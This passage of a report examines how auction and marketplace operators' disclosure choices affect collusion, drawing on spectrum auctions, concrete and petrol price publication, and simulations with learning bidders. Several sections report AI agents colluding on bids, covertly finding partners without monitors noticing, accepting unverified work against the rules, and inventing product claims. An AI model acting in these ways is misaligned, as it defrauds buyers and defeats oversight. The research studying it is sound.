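By bidding only 1.2, the middle advertiser limited what it could be made to pay. It pays whatever the lowest-value advertiser bids. With disclosure, the lowest-value advertiser can calculate that every bid below the middle one earns it nothing, so its bids vary across that whole range. If the middle advertiser bids 1.6, the lowest can bid as much as 1.4, which is more than a click is worth to it, and still not win. When Decarolis and colleagues forced the middle bid up to 1.6 for one period, the lowest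 advertiser raised its own bid, so competing harder drew a costly response from a rival, much as in a cartel. All three advertisers returned to their old bids within two to five periods.

Without disclosure, the lowest advertiser stays at 1 or below. When it tried bidding above 1, it sometimes won a slot at a loss because another advertiser happened to be experimenting with a low bid. It never learns that most such bids would have been harmless. Because its bids stay low, the middle advertiser can bid 1.6 without paying more.

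This result differs from Banchio and Skrzypacz's because the programs used the disclosed bids differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs used them only for counterfactual updates, while those in the search auction also remembered them and could choose a different bid after each combination. When Decarolis and colleagues removed this memory but kept the counterfactual updates, revenue returned to roughly its level with hidden bids. It also returned to about that level, at 8.57, when they kept the memory but set δ to zero, which stopped the programs from planning ahead. So counterfactual updates alone did not lower revenue, which fell when programs could also remember the bids and plan ahead.

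The effect of disclosure also depends on the auction format and the bidders. In a first-price auction, a program that never learns the rival bid has trouble working out how much it overpaid. Hiding bids hinders learning less in the search auction, because the winner pays someone else's bid. Unlike an auction between two equal bidders, the search auction also had an advertiser that could not profit from a slot at the usual prices but could make one more expensive.

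The 22% probably overstates what an operator would gain, because advertisers always know what they paid, even if the operator hides everything else. When the programs remembered their own last price, revenue was 7.79, only 8% more than with full disclosure. But hiding bids raised revenue by 82% in a variant where the top slot brought 100 clicks and the next two only three and one.

Disclosure may have hardly any effect in other auctions. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Q-learning sellers set prices and bid for ads on a shopping platform. Letting them see rivals' ad bids barely changed the platform's revenue or the sellers' profits, although collusion was slightly higher.

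Google tells bidders the minimum bid to win after its first-price display auctions but keeps rivals' bids private in its search auctions. Each choice is more profitable for the operator in the corresponding simulation, although Google has given reasons other than profit, such as privacy, for restricting search data.

### Does it hold for other programs?

Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that their remedy might backfire if bidders switched to programs that remember recent bids. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) provides some evidence on this by varying many features of an auction at once and estimating how much each contributes to revenue. Its first experiment has 1,024 runs with Q-learning bidders that all value the item at 1. The experiment varies ten features, each of which has two settings. These features include the auction format, the number of bidders, δ, whether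 the programs remember the previous winning bid, and whether they make counterfactual updates.

The results don't support a simple disclosure rule. In one experiment, revenue rose by about 4% when bidders remembered the previous winning bid. In a second experiment, in which values changed from auction to auction, giving Q-learning bidders the same information lowered revenue by about 22%. The drop could be due to collusion or to slow learning, since a program that distinguishes more situations has less experience of each, and every run lasted only 100,000 auctions. Rawat ranks the effects without trying to explain them, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

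In Rawat's first experiment, counterfactual updates lowered revenue by about 9%, the reverse of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found. The reduction was about 4% in first-price auctions. Rawat's figures are averages over many settings, and δ was zero in half of the runs, so there may have been less underbidding for the updates to correct. That would explain a small benefit but not a loss. So far, the evidence that the notice restores competition comes from a narrow set of conditions.

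The format's effect also differed between bidding programs. The table covers six experiments. LinUCB and Thompson sampling predict what each bid will earn in current conditions, without considering later auctions. Pacing programs, which Rawat describes as the dominant kind on major advertising platforms, raise or lower their bids to make a budget last.

| Bidding program | Revenue in first-price compared with second-price auctions | Change in revenue with four bidders instead of two, as a share of the average |
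|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | +1% (not significant) | +21% |
| Q-learning, changing values | −11% | +24% |
| LinUCB | −19% | +57% |
| Thompson sampling | −9% | +21% |
| Pacing, multiplicative adjustment | +9% | +54% |
| Pacing, adjustment to cumulative spending | +29% | +37% |

Adding two bidders affected revenue more than the auction format did in every experiment. For the pacing programs, quadrupling the budget had an even larger effect, raising revenue by 94% of the average in one experiment and 72% in the other.

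The pacing programs in these simulations would also not have used the minimum bid to win, because they adjust their bids according to what they have spent and do not consider rivals' bids. Low revenue in an advertising auction may therefore have nothing to do with collusion or with what bidders are told. Rawat similarly argues that tight budgets can produce low bids that look like collusion but respond to different remedies.

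### Language-model bidders with the notice

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an auction experiment closely modelled on Banchio and Skrzypacz's. Two agents based on GPT-4 bid for an item that both valued equally, and saw their results for the last 100 auctions. For each auction, the winner saw what bid would have been enough to win, and the loser saw the winning bid. The agents could also write down plans and observations for their next turn.

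Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. Agents whose prompts added that lower bids mean lower payments each earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, while those whose prompts added that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6%. The seller receives whatever the two bidders don't keep, so it got about 77% of the value with the first prompt and 99% with the second.

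So the notice did not guarantee competition, although the seller received much more than the 24% it got from Q-learning bidders without the notice. Fish and colleagues did not run their own auction without the notice, so their results don't show that it caused the difference. The test was also small, with 24 runs of 300 auctions, and used a model from 2023. They have since found high prices with the much newer GPT-5.2, but in their pricing experiment rather than an auction.

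These agents had a record of rival bids and an instruction to think about the long run, the two conditions that lowered revenue in the search auction. Yet a single remark in the prompt moved their bids from clearly low to nearly competitive. An operator controls the notice but not the prompts, which the principals write.

### What helps learning and what helps policing

In a first-price auction for a single item, a bidder needs only the best rival bid to calculate what any other bid would have earned, and the minimum bid to win provides this. The other losing bids and the bidders' names add nothing to the calculation, but they would help a cartel check who kept to an agreement. Stigler's concern applies most strongly to this extra information. In the glove market, the operator could tell the winner only the second-lowest offer and the losers only the lowest.

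In a second-price auction for a single item, bidders don't need to know rivals' bids, so the operator has less reason to disclose anything. When an auction sells several slots, a bidder has to know several rival bids to work out where a different bid would have placed it. To help bidders learn in these auctions, the operator has to reveal more of the information a cartel would want.

Notices can also mislead bidders whose ads win as a bundle. Lahaie and colleagues describe a 30-second commercial break for which one 30-second ad and two 15-second ads each bid 10. The two short ads win with a combined 20. Either could have bid almost nothing and still won, as long as the other bid 10, so a notice calculated separately for each would recommend almost nothing to both. If both followed it, the long ad would win. Lahaie and colleagues therefore propose notices that remain accurate when several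 bidders adjust at once, but they do not consider how bidders might use such notices to collude.

Bidders also need to trust the notice. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) considers an operator that does not change the outcome of any auction but sometimes shows the losers an invented higher bid so that they bid more next time. A cautious bidder can ignore what it is told after a loss, but then it learns more slowly. Its shortfall against the best fixed bid grows with the number of auctions *T* roughly as *T* to the power of 2/3, instead of the square root of *T*. Leaving constants aside, the shortfall after a million auctions is 10,000 instead of 1,000. An operator that wants the benefits of the notice may need to let an auditor check it against the actual bids.

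Even an honest and minimal notice helps a cartel somewhat. It reveals the rival's exact bid when there are two bidders, and the winning price to every loser when there are more. It helps most if the hospitals skip days at random, because a notice after every completed sale lets suppliers tell a skipped day from an undercut. An operator should therefore be more reluctant to send the notice where demand is irregular and sellers are few.

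Bidders can also police some arrangements without being told any bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz consider two bidders who take turns to win at almost nothing, and who compete forever if one of them wins out of turn. Each knows whether it won, so both notice a breach immediately. In a first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is to lose can cheat and earn nearly 1 now, or wait and earn nearly 1 in the next auction and in every second one after that. Waiting is worthwhile if

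δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1,

which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. In a second-price auction, almost any δ will do, because the bidder whose turn it is can protect itself with a high bid, as dealer A did with the scanner. With five suppliers taking turns, though, the one whose turn it was would know only that somebody had jumped the queue. The other three would not notice anything unless the operator announced who had won.

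## Hiding who is bidding

If five glove suppliers take turns winning the daily order, each has to know who won yesterday. Knowing each other's names also lets suppliers aim a price war at one cheat instead of at everybody, and divide up the customers, with each avoiding the hospitals that buy from another.

Hiding bidders' names makes all of this harder, but it does not prevent collusion that relies on the threat of a general price war.

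### Taking turns

In bid rotation, a different bidder wins each time and the others stay out or bid to lose. The bidders don't have to pay each other, because one that gives way now gets a turn later. The drawback is that the bidder whose turn it is may want the item least.

Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004), in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions*, studied bidders who cannot talk to or pay each other and who learn only who won each auction. They found that these bidders can do better than strict rotation but cannot capture the whole gain from collusion.

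In a simple scheme, two patient dealers meet every week at a second-price auction for a scanner. Each scanner is worth anywhere from $0 to $100,000 to each dealer, with every value equally likely, and there is no minimum price. The dealer with priority bids $100,000 if it wants the scanner, and the other dealer always bids $1. If the dealer with priority bids, the other dealer has priority the next week. If it stays out, the other dealer gets the scanner for nothing, and the first keeps its priority. The dealer with priority does best to stay out when the scanner is worth less than about $23,000 to it.

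| Arrangement | Average profit per dealer per auction |
|---|---|
| Competing | $16,700 |
| Strict rotation | $25,000 |
| Priority, with the right to pass | $29,500 |
| Scanner always goes free to the dealer that values it more | $33,300 |

The dealers still miss part of the gain, because the one with priority will take a scanner it values at $30,000 even if the other values it at $90,000. Exchanging messages would help them capture more of the gain. *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Aoyagi, 1998) describes a rotation scheme in which bidders exchange messages but no payments.

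Two dealers can do this without being told who won, but a larger group needs the winner's name. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn also found that larger groups come closer to full collusion, so announcing the winner's name could be quite valuable to a large group.

### How the FCC came to hide names

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that the FCC kept publishing names and bids after every round for more than a decade. In 2006, its staff proposed hiding the names in an auction of 1,122 mobile licences known as AWS-1. Small carriers objected, saying that their investors were reassured to see a market leader bid similar amounts, and that they needed to know which companies might become their neighbours because they would have to negotiate roaming agreements with them.

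*Auction of Advanced Wireless Services Licenses Scheduled for June 29, 2006* (2006) set out the FCC's compromise, which was to hide bidders' names only if competition looked weak. Each bidder made an upfront payment that bought "bidding units", which limited how many licences it could pursue at once. The FCC would divide the bidders' total units by the number needed to bid on every licence, counting no bidder for more than half that number. If the ratio was at least three, it would publish names as usual. If not, it would publish the amount of every bid but not who had made it.

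The ratio came to 3.04, so the names stayed visible. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes what looks like retaliation in that auction. T-Mobile led the bidding for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile bid to regain Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led since round 62. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again, and T-Mobile made no more bids for Columbia.

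When the ratio is this close to the threshold, a bidder can also easily push it across. A large bidder that wanted names published could have raised the ratio above three by making a bigger upfront payment, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

For its 2008 auction of licences in the 700 MHz band, the FCC dropped the threshold and hid bidders' names regardless of how much competition it expected. One of its reasons, given in *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007), was to stop bidders from keeping new competitors out. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, had said it suspected established companies of doing this to satellite-television firms in 2006, but it had no proof.

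In the FCC's 2008 auction, bidders saw only the leading bid on each licence after each round. The FCC held back bidders' names, the other bids and each bidder's remaining units until the auction ended. It also warned that a bidder who told the press it had stopped bidding might be breaking the rule against collusion. Google and Verizon supported the secrecy. Peter Cramton, who had documented the retaliation in the 1990s, argued on AT&T's behalf that secrecy would make the auction less efficient.

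### Did it reduce retaliation?

Bajari and Yeo searched the 2006 and 2008 auctions for retaliation, in which a bidder that had been outbid went on to bid for a licence that its rival wanted and in which it had shown no interest itself. Under the strictest of four definitions, they found 38 episodes in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Under the loosest, they found 317 and 275. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate under the strictest definition fell more steeply than the count, from about 23 to 5 per 10,000 bids.

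The 17 bouts are odd because a bidder that can't see names shouldn't know whom to retaliate against. Either some bidders worked out who their rivals were, or the search also picks up coincidences. If all 17 were coincidences, the same rate would account for about 8 of the 38 bouts in 2006, leaving around 30 that were probably retaliation.

This is decent evidence that hiding names helped, but other things changed too. The FCC raised its minimum bids relative to final prices and let bidders bid on packages of some licences. Different companies were buying different spectrum, and Verizon took more than half of it. Jump bids, which raise the price by more than necessary, fell from 186 to 10. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of hiding names, because in 2008 the FCC offered bidders only one or three possible amounts for each licence, compared with nine in 2006. Bajari and Yeo kept their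 conclusion cautious in the 2009 journal version of their paper.

### Recognising a bidder without its name

Hiding names is less useful if rivals can re-identify a bidder, that is, work out who it is from what they can still see. The FCC had to reveal some information about identities because its rules banned applicants for licences in the same area from discussing their bids. It sent each applicant a list of the others it must not talk to, so applicants knew the names of their possible rivals but not who was making which bid.

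In a market with few suppliers, that may be all they need. Suppose supplier D sees that an unnamed rival has undercut the collusive price of $6. The rival asked $5.95, and its bid arrived three seconds before the close. D has only three rivals, and knows their habits from earlier dealings:

| How often the supplier does this | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a price ending in 5 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
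| Bids in the last ten seconds | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Does both, if the habits are independent | 42% | 4% | 3% |

If D initially considers each rival equally likely to have cheated, Bayes' rule gives

A bid can help identify the agent that placed it even when the marketplace hides bidders' names. Suppose three agents are equally likely to have placed a particular bid before its contents are considered, and the probability of making that bid is 0.42 for agent A and 0.04 and 0.03 for the other two. The probability that A placed it is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.04 + 0.03) ≈ 86%.

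If the same supplier bids the same way the next day, the figures in the last row are squared, and the probability that it is A rises to about 99%. Hiding the time of each bid would help only a little, because after two days the prices alone would still give an 88% probability that the supplier is A.

Anonymity lasts longer in a bigger market. If D had 50 rivals, and all except A behaved like B, the probability would be 18% after the first day but 69% after the second.

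The calculation assumes that A doesn't change its habits. A could easily tell its agent to vary the last digit and the timing, and C could copy A's habits to get A blamed. Even so, 86% certainty could be enough for D to retaliate if it would lose little by targeting the wrong supplier.

### When the bidders are AI agents

Language-model agents may also reveal who they are through their wording. If suppliers can attach a note about delivery to their bids, a rival's agent might recognise who wrote it. The operator can replace notes with a fixed set of options, though buyers would lose some useful detail. Agents built on the same model may also make similar choices without recognising each other, and hiding names would not prevent that.

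Agents may also be able to find partners they don't already know. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some language-model agents could identify a willing partner among strangers on a public channel, often without monitors noticing.

Once agents have colluded, giving them new partners may not stop them, although Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs lost most of their collusive profit when they met unfamiliar partners. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested language-model agents in a game instead of a market. Two agents check each other's verdicts on pieces of code. The rules require an agent to reject its partner's work unless it has seen the complete log, but the log is always too long to send. Accepting usually earns a reward, and the agents collude when both accept anyway.

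After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono replaced one of the agents with a new one under the same name. When the reward had also stopped, the newcomer never accepted, while the remaining agent still accepted between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often returned within five rounds:

- With GPT-6-Luna, it returned in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.
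- With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15.
- With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it returned in every run, but new pairs also colluded every time.

Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was built on a different model. Wiping both agents' memories and stopping the reward ended it, but a marketplace operator can't normally wipe the memory of somebody else's agent.

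Price collusion probably depends more on the partner than behavior in Cahyono's game does. In that game, an agent benefits from accepting no matter what the other agent does, whereas a supplier that keeps asking $6 while a newcomer asks $5.99 sells nothing. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but new agents there did not behave competitively to begin with, so those tests could not show whether collusion had persisted. Still, the game's result gives an operator reason to doubt that banning one colluding agent, or renaming the agents, would change how the others behave.

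### What happens to reputation

The hospitals care who makes their gloves because some cheap gloves tear. If the operator hides names from the hospitals as well, a careless supplier can win again. A lasting pseudonym would let each supplier build a reputation, but rivals could also use it to collude, for example by taking turns winning with "Bidder 17" without knowing which company it is.

The operator could instead keep the reputation records itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language-model merchants wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to be honest. The platform couldn't check the features and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered each merchant's rating by

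*c* × (1 + 3.6 × current rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

with ratings running from 0 to 1 and no penalty for complaint rates below 7.5%. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. The penalty is higher for well-rated merchants because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise them less, so each complaint is likely to reflect more dishonesty.

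The merchants invented much less when inventing things lost them sales, at least when their prompts reminded them after each drop in rating to watch their reputation. The scheme needs a persistent record of each merchant, but the calculation doesn't require rivals to see it. An operator should be careful about what it does show. If only one glove supplier has a rating of 4.37 stars, the rating identifies it as well as a name would, while "four stars or above" gives away less.

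### One principal, several bidders

Anonymity also makes it easier for one participant to pose as several, which is called false-name bidding. The survey *Applications of Economic and Pricing Models for Wireless Network Security* (2017) warns that this can severely reduce a seller's revenue. Sellers also use false names to bid on their own items and push up the price. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% of sampled eBay Motors listings contained fake bids.

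False names can also hurt colluders. If all five glove suppliers ask $6, each sells 2,000 boxes a day. A supplier that secretly registers twice gets two of six equal shares, or about 3,333 boxes, without cutting its price. The others have the same incentive, and suppliers that agreed to take turns would face the same problem. Marshall and Marx found that a similar hidden second registration could break up a ring. This would still be a poor reason to allow false names, because the hospitals would think they had more suppliers than they did, and a supplier with a bad record could start again under a new name.

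Zeng argues that an operator can remove the incentive by also hiding how many bidders there are. In a first-price auction, bidders bid more when they think they have more rivals, so a seller gains by adding fake bidders if everyone can see the number. Hiding the number removes this gain, because the fake bidders then can't affect what the others bid, and the winner pays only its own bid. Zeng proves that, among auctions that maximise revenue and never leave a bidder with a loss, essentially only this kind of first-price auction removes the incentive for both buyers and sellers.

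The proof covers a single sale without collusion. Hiding the number of bidders won't necessarily stop a bidding ring. In *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a centrally organised ring that works even when outsiders don't know how many bids it has suppressed.

### Names that only the operator knows

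An operator can avoid many of these problems by identifying every bidder itself and hiding those identities from rivals. It would check each principal's identity at registration and treat all agents working for the same principal, or for companies under the same owner, as a single bidder. Requiring a deposit would make false names more expensive. In each auction, rivals would see either a new alias for each bidder or nothing. The hospitals would see a broad rating for each supplier while comparing offers and learn the supplier's name when they placed the order.

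The FCC's auctions worked partly like this. The FCC knew who was bidding throughout, and published the full record at the end so anyone could look for irregularities. Publishing the record is safer when the same bidders won't meet again for years. In the glove market, suppliers could use yesterday's names to work out whose turn it is today.

The hospitals are harder to control. They have to know who delivered the gloves, and may pass the name on when they bargain with other suppliers. The operator can forbid this in its terms, but would have trouble detecting it. With five suppliers and a few large hospitals, the operator should expect the winner's name to leak fairly often, and should not rely on aliases alone to prevent turn-taking.

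## Delaying, averaging and blurring published prices

Even when names are hidden, suppliers who learn of a price cut can respond with a general price war. Buyers use past prices to budget, and newcomers use them to decide whether to enter, so rather than stop publishing prices altogether, an operator could publish them late, as averages, or with random error added.

### How long a delay has to be

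Suppose that *n* equal sellers share the monopoly profit π and learn about a cheat only from the operator's price feed, which runs *k* periods late. A cheat takes nearly all of π for *k* periods, and after that everyone competes. Sticking to the high price is worthwhile if

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π × (1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = π(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a daily discount factor (δ) of 0.99, two sellers can collude if prices are published with a delay of at most 68 days. Five sellers can collude if the delay is at most 22 days.

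A δ of 0.99 a day implies quite impatient sellers, though. It gives profit a year from now about 3% of the weight of profit today. That might be realistic for sellers who see a 1% chance every day that the market will close or a new rival will ruin it. If sellers discount only for interest at 10% a year, the limits rise to about seven years for two sellers and more than two years for five. No operator would delay prices that long, so a delay works only on sellers who doubt that the arrangement will last.

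Faster repricing doesn't change these limits. If the hospitals bought gloves every minute instead of every day, a 68-day delay would cover 97,920 auctions, but δ per auction would rise to about 0.999993, and the two changes would cancel out. An hour's delay would cover 60 auctions and still have a negligible effect. An operator should therefore set the delay in days rather than auctions, so that a cheat keeps its full head start however quickly its rivals' agents can react.

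For a delay to work, sellers must also have no faster way to learn of price cuts. In the glove market, a seller that misses an order on a normal day can already tell that a rival has undercut it, so delaying the price feed achieves nothing. A delay can matter only where sales also fluctuate for other reasons.

### Noise and false alarms

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that choose how much to produce and then see the market price. Demand is random, so when the price is low, a firm can't tell whether demand was weak or a rival cheated by producing too much. The firms can still collude if they start a price war whenever the price falls below some threshold and end it after a set time. Weak demand can also push the price below the threshold, so these wars break out even when nobody has cheated.

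Suppose the two suppliers have a δ of 0.99 and the hospitals skip one day in five at random. A two-day price war after each day without an order is enough to deter cheating, and the suppliers keep about 72% of what they would earn if they could recognise a skipped day. If the hospitals skip two days in five, the price war has to last six days and the suppliers keep about 30%. So noise can save buyers a lot even if it never ends the collusion.

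An operator could try to create such noise by adding random error to the prices it publishes. It would have to draw the error once for each price. If the feed drew a new error for every request, an agent could request the same price 100 times and average the answers, which would shrink the typical error to a tenth of its size.

When there are only two sellers, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own. For this reason, Japan's competition authority refused to let the two firms in the country's titanium sponge industry exchange even aggregate data, as Awaya and Krishna (2020) note in *Information exchange in cartels*. If five glove suppliers charge $6 and one cuts its price to $5.50, the average falls to $5.90. The others then know that somebody cheated, but not who. A cut to $5.99 lowers the average by only a fifth of a cent, which the operator can hide by rounding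 to the nearest cent.

Averages over time need periods that don't overlap. Suppose the operator publishes each supplier's average price over the past seven days and updates it daily. If a supplier has been asking $6.00 every day and its average drops to $5.93, it must have asked about $5.51 that day. A weekly average published once a week would not reveal that day's price.

### When late or vague news helps a cartel

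Delaying published prices gives a colluder who cheats more time before the others can respond, but it can also make false alarms rarer. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that when partners see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct and the interest rate is low, reporting accumulated information sooner reduces the scope for cooperation. Sooner reporting helps cooperation if the partners can see each other's conduct perfectly.

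The two glove suppliers illustrate why. The hospitals again buy nothing one day in five, but the operator now reports the suppliers' sales to them every third day, covering all three days together. The suppliers start a price war only if one of them sold nothing on all three days. If nobody cheats, this happens in 0.8% of the three-day periods. Undercutting on a single day raises the chance to 4%. With δ at 0.99, a 44-day price war is enough to deter such undercutting. Because these wars are rare, the suppliers keep about 91% of the full collusive profit, compared with 72% when they learned their sales daily.

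The scheme works only if sales reports are delayed. If the suppliers heard about their sales every evening, they would know after a sale on the first day that no price war was coming, and both could safely undercut on the other two days.

A three-month delay would stop the same pair from colluding, because it exceeds their 68-day limit. An operator that delays its reports by only a few days may therefore help sellers collude, at least where demand is irregular and the sellers are patient.

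Some cartels have chosen to share only aggregate data. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how the members of a graphite cartel passed round a calculator and secretly entered their sales, so that they saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. All of these cartels were plainly illegal, so they can't have been aggregating their data to stay within the law. According to MIT News, companies under investigation have argued that they shared too little information to have colluded. These cases weaken that defence.

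Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that detailed data helps a cartel catch cheats and choose the right price, but also shows each member when and how to cheat most profitably. Suppose two glove suppliers have agreed to stay out of each other's regions. In one region, the home supplier charges $5 a box on the half of days when demand is low and $6 on the rest. The other supplier could sell there at a cost of $4.50 a box. If it doesn't know the day's demand, its best price is $5.99, which wins half the time and earns about 75 cents a box on average. If it does know, it can undercut by a cent every day and earn an average of 99 cents. More precise data makes cheating more tempting, so the suppliers have to be more patient to keep to their regions.

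Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this for cartels that divide up the market, if each member can always tell when someone else sells in its territory and needs no outside data to set prices there. Extra data then only helps members cheat. If members sometimes miss an intrusion, an intermediate amount of data can be best for the cartel. Where sellers compete for the same customers, the usual view often holds. Another paper by Sugaya and Wolitzky finds that full transparency is best for colluding sellers in some standard models with linear demand.

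An operator whose suppliers each have a home region should worry that blurring prices might help them keep to their own regions. The operator of the five glove suppliers needn't worry much about this, because all five bid for one order. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) describes a similar precaution inside a bidding ring. When the ring feared defections, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose, so they couldn't be sure of undercutting it.

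### What happened when governments published prices

Denmark in effect tested the publication of delayed prices. Its concrete makers had public list prices but gave large, confidential discounts. The competition authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they knew the real prices, so in October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's prices for two grades of concrete. The figures came out every quarter and were typically three months old. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices for these grades then rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1% to 2%.

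Price changes around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, look a lot like collusion. The authority published the January 1994 prices on April 8. Between April and July, prices at the four plants serving the city rose by 20% to 25%, then stayed roughly level. Individual plants' prices had at first differed from the mean by up to 30%, but by the end they differed by 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had gone.

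Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher, the plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. The study lacks a control group. It has no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published none. Prices rose much less in the other two regions, where the sample covered only half of the local plants or the plants stood far apart. This is consistent with collusion, but it could also mean that something else raised prices in Aarhus.

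The authority stopped publishing in 1996. If Albaek and colleagues are right, a three-month delay did not prevent collusion, even though some competition guidelines have treated data of about that age as safe to share. The detection condition makes this less surprising, since established concrete firms have little reason to discount the future at 1% a day. The delay may even have made matters worse, because April's prices are of little use to a builder asking for a quote in July, but a concrete maker can still use them to check whether its rival has stopped giving discounts.

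In 2012, Chile began requiring petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and to update them within 15 minutes of a change. The scheme started at different times in different parts of the country, so *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) could compare areas that had it with areas that did not have it yet. Margins rose by 9% on average under the scheme. They rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol.

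In Germany, Montag and co-authors found that a similar scheme lowered petrol and diesel prices by between 1% and 2% in the long run. Ater and Rigbi also found that prices fell after Israel required supermarkets to disclose them. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), most research links this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion.

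Disclosure can push prices either way because buyers and sellers both use the data. Cutting prices becomes more attractive if more buyers notice the cut, but less attractive if rivals notice it sooner and retaliate sooner. Luco models both effects by varying the share of informed consumers and the time sellers take to spot a rival's cut. His finding about drivers who search is the best evidence that this balance matters, because it compares areas under the same rule. The contrast between Chile and Germany is weaker evidence because the two countries differ in many other ways.

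In the glove market, the hospitals already see all five offers, so publishing them informs only the suppliers. The balance is harder to judge in an online shop, where buyers have to find the prices. The operator could show live prices to buyers and only averages to sellers. But a seller can send an agent that poses as a buyer, so the operator would have to check who is asking and limit how many prices each visitor can collect.

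Taking data away from sellers can also backfire. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied petrol retailers that shared detailed, frequent price data until one of them lost access after an antitrust settlement. Competition then became softer. Byrne and colleagues argue that a retailer that can't see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own prices, and the others can take that into account when setting theirs. An operator that restricts a feed should therefore restrict it for every seller.

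### Programs with late feeds

*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) tested delay directly by simulating markets in which two Q-learning sellers of differentiated products saw each other's price either one or four periods late. The sellers could change their own price either every period or every third period. Tadigotla also varied whether the sellers were identical and whether their costs fell partway through the test, and ran 60 simulated markets for each of the 16 combinations. The main question was whether the effect of slow repricing on buyers depended on how late sellers saw each other's prices. The estimate was almost exactly zero, but too imprecise to rule out a real effect in either direction.

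The averages for each combination are more useful to an operator, although Tadigotla did not test the differences between them. Eight pairs of combinations differ only in the delay. In three of these pairs, all with unequal sellers, the older feed lowered the sellers' joint profit by about 5% and left buyers better off. These differences look too large to be due to chance. In the other five pairs, profit changed by less than 2%. Buyers did worse than at the competitive benchmark in every combination, so the delay never restored competition.

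Theory gives little reason to expect a four-period delay to prevent collusion. The programs had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, at which two sellers of identical goods could collude with a delay of up to 13 periods. The products here were not identical, so that limit is only a rough guide, but four periods is well below it.

### Programs that see averages

Conjeaud and colleagues tested price averaging in a similar market with two Q-learning sellers. In one version, each seller saw its rival's current price just before setting its own. In the other, it saw only the rival's average price since it had last changed its own price. The experiment also varied how often the two sellers changed their prices simultaneously, from always to never.

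When the programs always changed prices at the same time, they colluded whether they saw current prices or averages. This is unsurprising, because the rival's price then stays constant between changes, so the average equals that price. When the programs changed prices independently, those that saw current prices still colluded strongly, and their responses to forced price cuts looked like punishment. Those that saw averages earned barely more than programs choosing at random and showed hardly any sign of punishment.

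Conjeaud and colleagues recommend that platforms publish statistics aggregated over time instead of current prices. They also suggest that random timing alone could help. Programs that saw no prices colluded when they moved at the same time, but priced close to the competitive benchmark when they didn't. This was because one program's return to a high price no longer coincided with the other's.

This is the most encouraging result for an operator, but the experiment had only two sellers and ten runs for each setting with price data. A program that sees only an average doesn't know the price it is currently competing against, so it may be learning badly and not just failing to collude. The result does not carry over to the daily glove auction, where all suppliers bid at the same time, because the average since a supplier's last bid would be yesterday's price. To hide individual days' prices,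 the operator would have to average over several auctions, which was not tested in the experiment.

### Programs that see noisy prices

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to Green and Porter's model. Two Q-learning programs acted as producers, each choosing among 15 output levels. The price was a demand figure, randomly set at 290 or 310, minus their combined output. The programs saw only the previous price, so they often couldn't tell weak demand from a rival's extra output. The table gives their profit gain, where 100% means full collusion.

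| What the programs saw | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both producers' past output | 84% | 80% |
| The past price only | 90% | 76% |

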